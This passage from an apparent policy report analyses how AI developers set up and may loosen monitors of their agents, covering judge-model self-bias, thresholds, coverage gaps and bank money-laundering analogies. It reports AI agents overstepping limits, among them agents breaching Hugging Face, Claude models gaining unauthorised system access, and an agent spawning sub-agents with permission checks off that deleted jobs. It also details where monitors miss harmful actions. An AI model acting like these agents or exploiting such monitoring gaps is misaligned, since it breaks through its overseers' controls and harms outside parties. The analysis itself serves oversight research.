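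*OpenSkillRisk* (2026) found larger problems. It tested agents on risky third-party add-ons and had three models judge each run. Under the instructions, even attempting a forbidden action counted as dangerous, but Claude Haiku 4.5 often judged failed attempts safe, which made it systematically more permissive. Gemini 3 Flash Preview worked through a command-line program that could open the evidence files, but it used no tools in 64.5% of its completed judgements. Its verdicts often rested on the instructions and a description of the task. A monitor built this way would look normal from outside, because a reputable model would produce a verdict on every run.

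All three judges nonetheless sorted the tested models into the same two groups, more dangerous and less dangerous. Judges may therefore be more reliable for ranking agents than for deciding whether to block a particular action, which is what a monitor has to do.

The choice of judge can reverse the result of a safety test. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) used a committee of judges to measure whether a patch made small language models safer. When it scored the same responses with one judge at a time, the patch's apparent effect sometimes switched between improvement and deterioration. A developer could try three judges, report only the most favorable result, and claim an improvement that the other two judges' scores contradict.

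### Leniency towards a model's own work

Many developers use a judge made by the same company as the agent. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) notes that developers often build monitors from their own internal models, and that these monitors are now the main oversight of agents inside AI companies. If such judges favour models from the same company, the developer has a lenient monitor even if it didn't intend to.

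A judge's bias toward its own model family is hard to measure, because the judge may prefer that family's answers when they are in fact better. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) addressed this by keeping the answers fixed and changing the judge. They used four families of openly available models (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi), and a larger model from each family compared answers written by smaller ones. The four judges each compared answers to 194 prompts for six pairings of families, in both orders of presentation, which gave 9,312 judgements.

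Each model family's answers did better with a judge from the same family, by between 3.4 percentage points for Llama and 8.4 for Gemma. Qwen's answers received 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and an average of 54.4% from the other three. Much of the effect seemed related to familiarity, as judges found text from their own family easier to predict. Answer order had a larger effect. When the researchers swapped the order of the two answers, the judges picked a different winner 55.4% of the time.

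*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) examined models that ranked answers to medical questions and found that every judge placed its own answer higher than outside judges did. Hiding which model had written each answer removed only about 8% of this bias.

The effect varies between models. *Play Favorites* (2025) adjusted for the quality of the answers and found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own output, while older Claude models hardly did and Llama 3 8B marked its own output down. It found that Llama and Mistral models did not favour output from their own families, whereas Awuni and colleagues found a small family preference in Llama. All these studies concern the quality of answers, so they give no direct estimate of how many harmful actions a related judge would miss. Hall and Thompson have begun to study whether models faithfully audit other models from the same company,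 but their October test does not answer that question.

The evidence closest to monitoring comes from *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026), which tested ten models on tasks such as reviewing code and rating the risk of actions on a computer. In the baseline, the model reviewed an action in a new conversation. In the comparison, the same action appeared in one of the model's own turns, and the model rated it in that turn or in reply to a follow-up question.

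Models rated an action as safer and more correct when the conversation implied that they had taken it themselves. In one setting, this made the judge five times more likely to approve a code change in which an agent had followed a planted malicious instruction. In a simulation involving confidential emails, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own act.

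Khullar and colleagues also measured how well judges separated working code from faulty code. They used AUROC, the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen working piece higher than a randomly chosen faulty one. It fell from 0.99 when the model rated the code in a new conversation to 0.89 when it wrote and rated the code in the same response. Letting models reason more did not reliably help. Telling a judge that it had written the code usually changed its rating by less than half a point out of 10, so the bias comes mainly from where the code appears in the conversation.

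Developers can largely avoid this bias by copying the action into a new conversation. But asking for the judgment in the existing conversation is simpler and can be cheaper, because the model has already processed the text. A developer who does this may not notice the extra misses, which appear only in a test on the agent's own fresh output. Monitor tests often use stored examples that another model wrote, and on such examples, judging in the existing conversation still scored 0.99 in the coding experiment. Khullar and colleagues used simple tasks and short conversations, so the size of the effect in long agent runs is unknown.

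### Reasons to use a related judge anyway

A judge from the same family as the agent may be the best available. An AI laboratory's newest model may be more capable than any it could buy, and the spread of miss rates in *AutoMonitor-Bench* suggests how much capability matters. Suppose an in-house judge would miss 10% of harmful actions if it were impartial, but leniency doubles that to 20%. It would still be a better choice than an impartial outside judge that misses 40%.

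Using an outside judge also means giving another company whatever the agent reads and writes. For the online shop, that includes customers' order records. For a laboratory, it includes unreleased code and the reasoning of unreleased models, which a competitor would want. OpenAI makes a related argument, according to IT Brief Australia, that automated review protects privacy because people see only the interactions that appear problematic. An outside judge may also have less to read, because some companies do not reveal their models' full reasoning. Only 4,426 of METR's 10,919 transcripts include it.

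These are good arguments, especially for laboratories. They are weaker for a shop that already sends its conversations to one AI company and could choose a judge from another under a similar contract. They also leave open the worry that related models share blind spots. METR used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to help analyse OpenAI's agents when it investigated the Hugging Face breach. Hall and Thompson report that METR found the model often uncritically adopted the agents' perspective. METR could not tell from the investigation whether another company's model would have been more sceptical.

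A developer could keep the in-house judge for most traffic and have an unrelated model reread a sample. If confidentiality matters, the developer could run an openly available model on its own machines, though that model may be weaker. monika_j and Hobbhahn propose that independent evaluators test the claim that a monitor can be trusted, separately from whether it is capable and covers enough.

### What the policy counts as harmful

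The policy's definition of harm determines which unflagged transcripts count as misses. Judge B, for example, flagged 20 transcripts, including 15 of the 50 harmful ones. Suppose the developer narrows the definition so that only 20 of those 50 still qualify, including all 15 that B caught. B's catch rate rises from 30% to 75% and its accuracy from 96% to 99%, although the judge has not changed and the people affected by the other 30 actions are no better protected.

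A narrow definition of misbehavior is sometimes sensible. METR labels a transcript as reward hacking if the agent attempts to cheat, but it acknowledges that one could count only successful attempts. A shop that cares about immediate losses might reasonably ignore an agent's failed attempt to email its customer list, but a laboratory that wants early warning should count failed attempts because the next one may succeed.

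*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* notes that guard models, which are AI models trained specifically to label text as safe or unsafe, are often tied to their makers' own lists of harms. The guard models it tested had no category for an agent that follows planted instructions. A developer could publish a policy against this, install one of these models and still have nothing that checks for it.

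A vague instruction, such as one to flag "inappropriate sharing of sensitive data", leaves the judge to decide what is inappropriate and what is sensitive. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found judge models less reliable on subjective criteria and on nuanced or regulated kinds of harm. A more precise instruction would tell the judge to flag any message that sends a customer's name, address or order history outside the company unless the recipient is on an approved list. That version would have wrongly flagged the email to the accountant in the first section, but a person can check whether the judge applied it correctly.

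The judge's instructions may differ from the public policy, even when that policy is precise. The shop could publish a promise that its agent never discloses customers' personal data without permission, while the judge's instructions mention only payment cards and passwords. The judge could then follow its instructions perfectly and still allow the agent to disclose order records. This can happen by accident, for instance when lawyers update the public page and nobody tells the engineers. The difference can also have a legitimate purpose, because publishing detailed instructions would help attackers evade them. In that case, a developer could show the full text to an assessor under a confidentiality agreement and publish a summary that the assessor considers fair.

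### What developers disclose

Most agent developers publish too little for anyone to look for such a gap. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) recorded public information about 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025. They looked for eight items on safety, evaluation and social impact for each agent and found no information for 135 of the 240. For 25 agents, the developer disclosed no results from internal safety tests, and for 23 they found no information about third-party testing. Only four agents had a published safety document about the agent itself and not just the model inside it.

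Platforms on which businesses build their own agents disclosed no information on 66% of the safety items, compared with 44% for chat assistants. These platforms generally offer guardrails as optional modules and leave customers to set them up. For many of the platforms, Staufer and colleagues could not tell from public information whether anyone can monitor an agent's individual runs. Anthropic's Claude Code was the only agent with information on all eight items.

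An empty field doesn't prove that a safeguard is missing, since some of these companies may have excellent monitors that they have never described. The researchers used only published material and did not test the agents. They gave companies four weeks to make corrections, but developers of only four agents sent substantive comments.

### When developers rewrite their own commitments

The largest AI developers publish commitments in documents usually called frontier safety frameworks. These cover catastrophic risks and focus more on models than on monitoring individual agents, but the same conflict arises because each company writes, interprets and amends its own. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% to 34%,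 with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so a large part of the shortfall isn't due to the field being new.

The study's criticism of vague language applies equally to monitors. Most of the companies used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions such as pausing development. Limits on risk relied on words like "severe" and "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Some commitments became weaker in later versions, and without a log of changes and reasons, outsiders could not easily tell whether a company was making a sensible revision or backing away from the commitment. The study assessed the companies' documents, not their conduct, which may be better or worse.

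OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, allows OpenAI to lower its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI reasons that such a release would raise the risk to the world whatever OpenAI did, and so limit what its own safeguards could achieve. To make this adjustment, OpenAI must confirm that the situation has really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that it does not meaningfully add to the overall risk, and remain more protective than the other developer.

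Stating those conditions is better than saying nothing, but OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met most of them. Stelling and colleagues point out that several frameworks measure risk relative to competitors, which could let standards decline collectively. If each company promises only to be a little safer than the least careful one, they can all become less safe without breaking their promises.

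Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it removed its unilateral commitments to pause from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Earlier versions committed the company to stop training or deploying more capable models if it could not implement adequate safeguards. Anthropic argued that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. The new version separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the industry should do, and provides for regular public reports on risk.

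Anthropic's argument may well be right. But any developer in a race could make it, and accepting it frees Anthropic from a very expensive obligation, so an outsider cannot infer much about the company's motives from the change. It is safer for anyone relying on a declared monitoring policy to ask how much notice the developer must give before changing it, and whether old versions stay public.

### When a declared policy becomes enforceable

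No general US law requires a company to monitor its agents, but a company that says it does can be liable if the claim is deceptive. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive practices in commerce. Under the Federal Trade Commission's (FTC) policy since 1983, a statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their decisions. The FTC does not have to prove intent to deceive. If a shop advertises that a monitor checks every action its agent takes, but the monitor checks only a quarter of them, the advertisement could be illegal even though the weak monitoring itself is not.

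The FTC has already applied this rule to claims about accuracy. In 2025 it brought a case against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that independent testing found the detector only 53% accurate on general text. The resulting order barred the company from making such claims without reliable evidence.

Judge B is a harder case because its 96% figure is correct. Legally, a true figure can still be deceptive, because the test is the overall impression a statement gives. If customers reasonably understood "96% accurate" to mean that the monitor catches 96% of harmful actions, when it catches 30%, the FTC could argue that the claim was deceptive. The developer would reply that it used the ordinary definition of accuracy. Publishing both error rates could avoid the dispute.

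This law is a limited deterrent. In most cases the FTC cannot impose a civil penalty for a first deceptive statement. Instead, it obtains an order, and penalties follow if the company breaks it. The FTC also has to learn that the statement was false, which is difficult when only the developer can see the monitor's settings. And because the law protects people whom the statement misleads, it only indirectly benefits a stranger whose records the agent leaks and who never read the shop's policy.

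California has made some safety commitments more directly enforceable. Its law SB 53 requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework that also covers internal use of their models. Stelling and colleagues note that a company can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, although it is still unclear what would count as a violation.

Both laws penalise companies whose conduct doesn't match their statements, and a company can avoid a mismatch by saying less. Suppose one developer declares that a judge model reads every tool call before it runs and that a person reviews every alarm within 24 hours. One weekend without a reviewer makes this false. Its rival declares that it "may use automated tools to monitor agents where appropriate", which stays true even if its monitor only keeps logs and nobody reads them. The developer with the better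 monitor faces the greater legal risk, so its lawyers have good reason to recommend the rival's wording.

Developers also have a reason to keep public statements about their monitors vague, because the monitors' configurations change over time. An engineer who excludes one noisy tool from the monitor can make a sentence on the company's website untrue without knowing that the sentence exists. Customers who pay more for specific promises would give developers a reason to be specific, but only if those customers believed the promises. A legislature could remove much of the advantage of vagueness by prescribing what every declaration must contain, such as the monitor's coverage, its catch and false-alarm rates on a stated test, and the date its policy last changed. Leaving out a figure would then be a violation in itself, but mandatory audits would be needed to establish whether the published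 figures were true.

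## Setting thresholds, coverage and escalation

Once a developer has chosen a judge model and written its policy, it still has to decide when the monitor raises an alarm, which activity it checks and what happens after an alarm. Harmful actions are rare and reviewers are expensive, so the developer is under constant pressure to limit the number of alarms, which affects all three decisions.

### Fewer alarms, more misses

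Suppose an agent takes 1,000,000 actions a day, of which 100 are harmful, and the developer is choosing between two thresholds.

| | Strict threshold | Loose threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions caught | 90 | 60 |
| Harmful actions missed | 10 | 40 |
| False alarms | about 10,000 | about 1,000 |
| Alarms to review | about 10,090 | about 1,060 |
| False-alarm rate | 1% | 0.1% |
| Share of alarms that are real | 0.9% | 5.7% |
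| Accuracy | 99.0% | 99.9% |

If each alarm takes five minutes to review, the strict threshold creates about 840 hours of work a day, enough for 105 people on eight-hour shifts. The loose threshold needs 11 people. Switching to it cuts the review load by about 90% but lets through four times as many harmful actions.

The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless actions that the monitor flags, so it doesn't measure how many harmful actions the monitor misses. A developer that loosens the threshold can truthfully announce that it has cut the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1%, that accuracy has risen, and that the alarms its reviewers see are now six times as likely to be real. A customer would notice the problem only in the miss rate, which rises from 10% to 40%.

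The loose threshold may still be the right choice. Each of the 30 extra catches under the strict threshold comes with 300 extra false alarms, which cost $6,000 at $20 each. If a miss does $10,000 of harm, the strict threshold is worth the extra cost, but a developer would choose it only if it bore at least 60% of that harm.

The size of the review team also matters. If the developer has only 11 reviewers and they pick alarms at random, they will review nine or ten of the 90 real ones under the strict threshold and all 60 under the loose one. If they start with the highest scores, they will review the same 1,060 alarms under either threshold. With a fixed team, the staffing budget effectively sets the threshold, much as it did at banks that capped their alerts at what their staff could handle.

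### The error rates Anthropic published for Claude Code

Anthropic has published figures that show this trade-off in a real product. Its coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked the user to approve commands and file changes, but *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) explains that people tire of this and stop reading what they approve. In auto mode, a two-stage classifier decides instead, and the second stage clears many of the actions that the first would have blocked. gu-log (2026), a blog that summarises Anthropic's post, gives these results.

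| Test set | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls | False alarms | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions in which the agent overstepped | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms but multiplies the misses by roughly 2.5 to 3. There is a good case for accepting this, because without the second stage the classifier would interrupt about one harmless action in twelve (8.5%), and many users would turn it off. Anthropic could have advertised only the 0.4% false-alarm rate, and it deserves credit for also publishing the 17% miss rate.

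The 17% corresponds to nine misses out of 52, and with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The first stage's 6.6% doesn't match any whole number of cases out of 52, so it is presumably an average over several runs. Readers cannot inspect the 52 cases or check how Anthropic labelled them. If the cases were found because someone noticed the damage, the set omits overstepping that nobody noticed, which the classifier may also be worse at catching.

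Outsiders can also test Claude Code because it is on sale. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a stress test with 128 scenarios that varied, among other things, how risky a task was and how much it could affect. A Claude Opus model labelled the agent's 253 actions, and people verified the labels. The classifier missed 115 of the 142 actions that exceeded the agent's authority, or 81%, and blocked 22 of the 111 acceptable ones, or about 20%. The 81% does not contradict Anthropic's 17%, because these cases were hard by design, but a published miss rate is of little use without a description of the test set.

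In August 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for most subscribers. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which 1,053 paid testers each worked through a coding session where one permission prompt was swapped for a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 143 of these commands (13.6%), and auto mode's classifier blocked 937 (89%). Both stopped 137 of the commands, the classifier alone stopped 800, and the testers alone stopped six.

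The testers had none of their own code at stake, so they may have been less careful than a developer at work. Still, real users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, which suggests that many don't read them closely either. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, since it reports that business customers using auto mode complete about 25% more code changes.

Anthropic did not fully control the most convincing test in the announcement. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions and shared some of the successful ones with Anthropic, which strengthened the classifier. Apollo then retested it on attacks Anthropic had never seen. On the new set, the classifier caught about half the attacks it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

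Anthropic warns that 7% is not the miss rate on real traffic. The announcement also gives no false-alarm rate for the strengthened classifier, so a reader cannot tell how much of the improvement came from blocking more actions overall.

### Activity that the monitor never checks

A developer can exempt some activity from monitoring without changing the threshold. Exempt activity raises no alarms and adds no review work, and any misbehavior in it doesn't count as a miss by the monitor.

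A monitoring percentage can hide an exemption if the exempt traffic is left out of the calculation. OpenAI claimed to have left less than 0.1% of traffic unmonitored, which Charnock and colleagues set against the Hugging Face breach. The claim comes from an account of how OpenAI monitors its internal coding agents, so it can be true despite the gap behind the breach. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that the monitoring system for those agents had checked tens of millions of coding sessions in five months. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. OpenAI acknowledges in its technical report on the incident that its monitoring of models' reasoning had concentrated on internal coding rather than on research workloads.

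A coverage figure depends on which sessions the developer counts. Suppose a company runs 10 million coding sessions and monitors all but 10,000 of them. It also runs a million research sessions and monitors none. It can report that 0.1% of coding sessions go unmonitored, even though about 9% of all sessions do. A developer that reports a coverage percentage therefore needs to list what it counted and what it left out.

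OpenAI has since extended this monitoring to the training and evaluation of its most advanced models, and says it aims to cover every workload in which a model can use tools. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the company is putting significantly more computing power into the monitoring.

OpenAI says the new system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Outsiders cannot rerun that test. OpenAI also used what it learned from the incident to make a monitor better at recognising this kind of behaviour. If the deployed system includes those improvements, its success on this incident is weak evidence that it would catch a different one.

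Anthropic had a similar gap. In July 2026 it disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests in another company's environment. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), its monitoring work had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties. The company had monitored some high-risk tests in real time, but generally it only ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. It has since extended this retrospective monitoring to most other internal use of agents.

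Exemptions can also cover individual people. ai.rud.is recounts a case from Anthropic's August risk report in which an employee's AI use was neither logged nor monitored. The employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions, the agent launched other agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of these deleted many jobs. Anthropic learned about the agents from the damage. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

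A larger exemption involved filters on a model's answers rather than an agent monitor. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that these filters did not run for eleven months on traffic from about 50,000 contractors who gave feedback on Anthropic's models. According to ai.rud.is, the setting that disabled the filters also disabled the log of what they would have flagged, so nothing reached a reviewer. Anthropic later searched the transcripts it had kept and found no evidence of concerning misuse. It could not have done so without those transcripts, which is a good reason to store records even of activity a developer decides not to monitor.

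### Sampling and cheaper monitors

A developer that doesn't want to exempt a category of traffic entirely can monitor a random sample of it. Sampling is much more likely to catch repeated behavior than a single event. If a monitor reads 0.2% of some traffic, the rate Anthropic reported for much of its internal tool use, a harmful action that happens once has a 1 in 500 chance of being read. If it happens ten times, the chance that the monitor reads at least one instance is 2%, and it reaches 50% after about 350 instances. At a 25% sampling rate, the chance passes 50% after three instances. According to ai.rud.is, the hacking incidents that led Anthropic to raise its estimate of misalignment risk all occurred in the traffic it sampled at 0.2%.

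The same sample can also yield different coverage figures. Anthropic's more thorough monitor samples 25% of consequential tool calls, but roughly half of the text from agent set-ups passes through it at some point, presumably because each sampled call includes earlier parts of the conversation. A company could report either 25% or about 50%. The higher figure is fair for a monitor that reviews past conduct, but it would be misleading for one meant to stop actions before they happen.

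To save money, developers often send most activity to a cheaper, weaker monitor, which keeps nominal coverage at 100%. Charnock and colleagues warn that the rules for sorting activity can send high-risk work to that monitor by mistake.

Suppose a strong monitor catches 90% of harmful actions and a cheaper one catches 50%. The developer sends the tenth of its traffic that it considers riskiest to the strong monitor and the rest to the cheaper one. If that tenth contains 80% of the harmful actions, the system catches 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82%. If the sorting rule is no better than chance, the tenth contains only 10% of the harmful actions and the system catches 54%. The developer could report full coverage in both cases, since every action is monitored, and might not know which case it was in.

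Anthropic divides the work between its two monitors in a similar way. One runs on Claude Opus 4.6 and checks all the extended reasoning from common set-ups, while the other runs on the newer Opus 4.8 and checks samples. This may well be a sensible use of a limited budget, but an outsider would need each monitor's catch rate on the traffic it receives to judge that.

### What happens after an alarm

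A monitor that only records can detect harm without preventing it. Before the Hugging Face breach, for example, a security tool reported to OpenAI on 27 June that something inside the research environment was scanning for open network connections. OpenAI says its responders traced this to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using a software package server as a message board and as a route to other systems. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped.

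The agents' activity knocked the server offline on 4 July. OpenAI repaired it and restarted the security tests on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again the next day and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Stopping the June run might not have prevented this, because the agents later exploited a different flaw. But 27 June would count as a catch in a table of catches and misses.

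In June, the run continued while its significance was unclear. OpenAI has since changed what its staff should do when they are unsure. It aims to notify them within 30 minutes of its reasoning monitors detecting something concerning, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If responders cannot conclusively establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

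The new rule would allow about an hour between detection and a pause. That would have been fast enough for a break-in that developed over days, but not for an agent that can delete a cluster's jobs in seconds. For fast actions, the monitor has to block the action before alerting a person. Anthropic now has a classifier that does this in its evaluations. When a model aggressively probes its test environment, tries to escape, or unexpectedly gains internet access, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

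A developer can also add a filter that discards alarms it classifies as false before they reach the reviewers. The strict threshold from the start of this section gives 90 catches and 10,000 false alarms. A filter that discards 95% of the false alarms and a third of the real ones would leave the reviewers with 500 false alarms and 60 real ones. The reviewers would then see no more harmful actions than under the loose threshold, but the developer could still publish a catch rate of 90%.

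Anthropic has acknowledged that it doesn't always measure this loss. Charnock and colleagues cite the company's August 2026 risk report, in which it says it sometimes updates its filters without evaluating the effect on recall, the share of harmful actions that the system catches. Anthropic also had not extensively evaluated the stages in which a model summarises alarms and people review them.

The developer could keep 200 past alarms that turned out to be real, along with some staged attacks, and run every new filter on them before switching. This basic test would take an afternoon, and it would reveal a problem if, for example, the old filter passed 190 of the 200 alarms and the new one passed only 150.

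Human reviewers can also mistake real alarms for false ones. Anthropic reports that this happened when it vetted training environments, the simulated tasks on which its models practise. Automated monitors flagged some environments as flawed, for instance because a model could cheat in them, but reviewers wrongly dismissed some of the flags, so the flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing environments faster than its systems could vet them, and a person had to rule on each one that was flagged.

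Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag and wants to improve its monitors' precision, the share of their flags that are correct. Fewer false alarms would help tired reviewers. But a developer can also raise precision by loosening the threshold, as the table at the start of this section shows, so it needs to track recall too. Anthropic's 31 August post describes many changes to monitoring but does not mention testing filter updates for misses.

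Alarm counts are hard to interpret even when a company publishes them. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI's coding monitor raised about 1,000 moderate alerts over the same five months and none at the highest severity. Many of the moderate alerts came from OpenAI's own staged tests. These counts could mean that the agents behaved well or that the threshold was high.

OpenAI also reported that the monitor had flagged every interaction that employees had separately raised as a concern. That is useful evidence, but it covers only problems that employees noticed. They may have missed many if they are like the testers in Anthropic's experiment, who rejected 13.6% of the dangerous commands.

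### What would show that the conflict of interest mattered

None of these cases shows that a developer loosened its monitoring because other people would bear the harm. Most look like oversights. A company that wanted less scrutiny would be unlikely to choose to let an agent delete its own jobs, and both companies have since accepted disruption to make their checks stricter. Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month in April 2026, before the July incidents, to rebuild how it vetted them. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI wrote that the Hugging Face incident had caused great cost and delays to its research.

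Organisations that don't sell agents can also lose control of a test. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave models internet access in a hacking challenge that it ran 122 times. ai.rud.is reports that agents took unauthorised action against real targets in ten of the runs.

OpenAI's coverage gap fits the pattern you would expect from the incentives. The company closely monitored agents that worked on its own code but did not read the reasoning of agents whose tests involved attacking computer systems. However, it may simply have started with the most common use of its agents. OpenAI was also exposed, along with outsiders, because the agents compromised its own research infrastructure.

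Internal records could help distinguish between these explanations. The most direct evidence would be a memo or message showing that staff pointed out a gap and estimated the harm to outsiders, and that a manager left the gap open to save review time. Without such a document, the history of the settings would help. If changes that reduce alarms go live untested, while changes that add alarms need a trial and a manager's approval, the process favours looser monitoring whatever anyone intended. For Anthropic's filters, an investigator could rerun each past version on the same set of real alarms and see whether the untested updates mostly made the filters miss more of them.

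An investigator could also compare activities that are equally dangerous but threaten different people. If a developer checks 25% of the actions that could damage its own systems but only 0.2% of equally risky actions that could damage someone else's, and monitoring costs the same for both, a likely explanation is that it cares more about harm to itself. Similarly, if developers tightened their thresholds soon after a change in the law made them liable for harm to outsiders, and no new incident or cheaper judge model explained the timing, that would be good evidence that they had kept the thresholds loose because the harm fell on others.

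## What banks did when they set their own alerts and risk models

Outsiders rarely see the internal records that would show why an AI developer loosened a monitor. US authorities have obtained similar records from banks, which must configure their own systems for detecting money laundering. Large banks also build models that determine how much capital they need, and economists have compared those models' forecasts with later losses.

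### How a bank watches for money laundering

Money laundering means disguising the proceeds of crime as legitimate funds. The US Bank Secrecy Act requires banks to run a programme against it and, when they find signs of it, to file a suspicious activity report with FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crimes bureau. The programme is meant to match the bank's risks, but the bank decides most of the design.

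The bank first writes scenarios, which describe patterns that may indicate laundering, and gives each one a threshold. One scenario might raise an alert when an account takes in more than $30,000 in cash in a week and sends most of it abroad within two days. Software applies the scenarios to whichever transactions the bank feeds into it. Analysts then review the alerts, dismiss the harmless ones and pass the rest to investigators, who decide whether to file a report.

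Examiners from a regulator, such as the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), can inspect a bank's alerts and risk models. But they don't set the thresholds or review each alert, and they depend heavily on what the bank's staff tell them.

### U.S. Bank fitted its alerts to its staff

A bank that sets its thresholds according to risk has to hire enough analysts to review the alerts. U.S. Bank, the fifth-largest bank in the country, instead limited the alerts to the number its existing staff could review.

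*Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against U.S. Bancorp*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, describes the practice using facts that the bank's parent company accepted in 2018. In December 2009, the officer in charge of the programme warned the chief compliance officer that staff were "stretched dangerously thin". The officer added that a regulator could easily argue, based on the bank's own test results, that it needed more alerts.

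In those tests, investigators examined a limited number of transactions that had fallen outside the alert limits. They regularly found that the bank should have reported more than 25% of them, and sometimes as many as 80%. The employees responsible repeatedly asked for more resources and lower thresholds, but the bank stopped the tests instead.

An OCC examiner had also repeatedly warned the bank not to base its monitoring on the size of its staff. Bank officials hid the limits from the OCC. One employee left them out of the minutes of a meeting, and the officer in charge told another senior manager that the programme was an effort to use "smoke and mirrors" on the regulator.

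The bank later estimated what it had missed in the six months before it began to fix the problem. Its analysis produced 24,179 additional alerts and 2,121 suspicious activity reports, or about one report for every eleven alerts. This yield was much lower than in the earlier tests, possibly because the analysis reached further below the old limits.

The penalties were far larger than the likely savings. If each of those extra alerts had taken three hours to review, the bank would have needed about 73 more analysts. At $100,000 a year each, they would have cost roughly $36 million over five years. The bank and its parent company agreed to pay $598 million to the Justice Department, the OCC and FinCEN, partly for other failures. On these assumptions, the limits would have seemed to save money only if the bank put its chance of such a penalty below about 6%, or didn't consider it.

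Some of the other failures occurred after staff had noticed a problem. In 2011, an investigator reported that Scott Tucker, a customer who ran an illegal lending business, was hiding behind shell companies. The bank closed some of his accounts but left others open, and it filed no suspicious activity report until prosecutors served it with a subpoena two years later. The bank already had the information it needed to file, so a lower alert threshold would not have helped.

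### TD Bank stood still, and Block set a high bar

TD Bank's main problem was that it chose not to automatically monitor domestic electronic transfers between bank accounts, most cheques and many other transaction types. Between January 2018 and April 2024, the unmonitored transactions made up 92% of its transaction volume, or about $18.3 trillion, according to the IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy*.

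Some exemptions could be reasonable, since many transfers between bank accounts are salaries and household bills. But the Department of Justice (2024) charged that TD prioritized a "flat cost paradigm" and failed to update its monitor despite repeated warnings. FinCEN found that the bank failed to report thousands of suspicious transactions worth about $1.5 billion. This total is a tiny part of the unmonitored volume, but it includes only the failures FinCEN identified.

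TD also added no new scenarios from at least 2014 until late 2022, while its business grew and it introduced products such as the payment service Zelle. A monitor can become weaker this way without anyone loosening it. Comparing the current settings with last year's helps catch an engineer's gradual changes, but it would have revealed nothing at TD because the settings had hardly changed. Someone also needed to compare the settings with the business. The same problem arises when a developer gives an agent a new tool without updating the judge's instructions.

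TD pleaded guilty, and its penalties included $1.43 billion in the criminal case and $1.3 billion from FinCEN. The bank admitted only the facts in its plea agreement with the Justice Department and neither admitted nor denied the other allegations (ABA Banking Journal, 2024).

New York's Department of Financial Services brought a case against Block, the company behind the payment service Cash App, over its thresholds for acting on bitcoin payments to wallets with links to terrorism. A wallet's exposure is roughly the share of its funds connected to such sources. CryptoSlate's *Block Inc faces $40 million fine for lax Bitcoin transactions oversight* reports that Block's system raised no alert until exposure passed 1% and did not block a payment until it passed 10%. If a wallet had handled $1 million, $9,000 of terrorism-linked money would have raised no alert, and $90,000 would have raised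 an alert without stopping the payment.

The regulator alleged that the 10% limit broke federal rules, according to Axios' *Block settles with New York for $40 million over compliance failures* (2025). A threshold above zero can be innocent, because a wallet may receive a trace of tainted money without its owner's knowledge. The regulator also alleged that Block filed suspicious activity reports late and rated transactions linked to mixers, services that obscure where cryptocurrency came from, as medium risk when its guidance called for high.

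Block paid $40 million, less than three days of Cash App's 2024 gross profit. It also had to retain an outside overseer of the regulator's choosing for a year. Claims Journal's *Jack Dorsey’s Block to Pay New York $40 Million in Cash App* (2025) reports that the company did not admit the findings. The regulator attributed the failures to a compliance operation that could not keep up with rapid growth, a less damning explanation than the one U.S. Bank's records support.

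These are cases that regulators found and chose to pursue, so they don't show how often banks set weak thresholds. To estimate that, it helps to look at many banks, including ones no regulator has accused of anything.

### Trading risk

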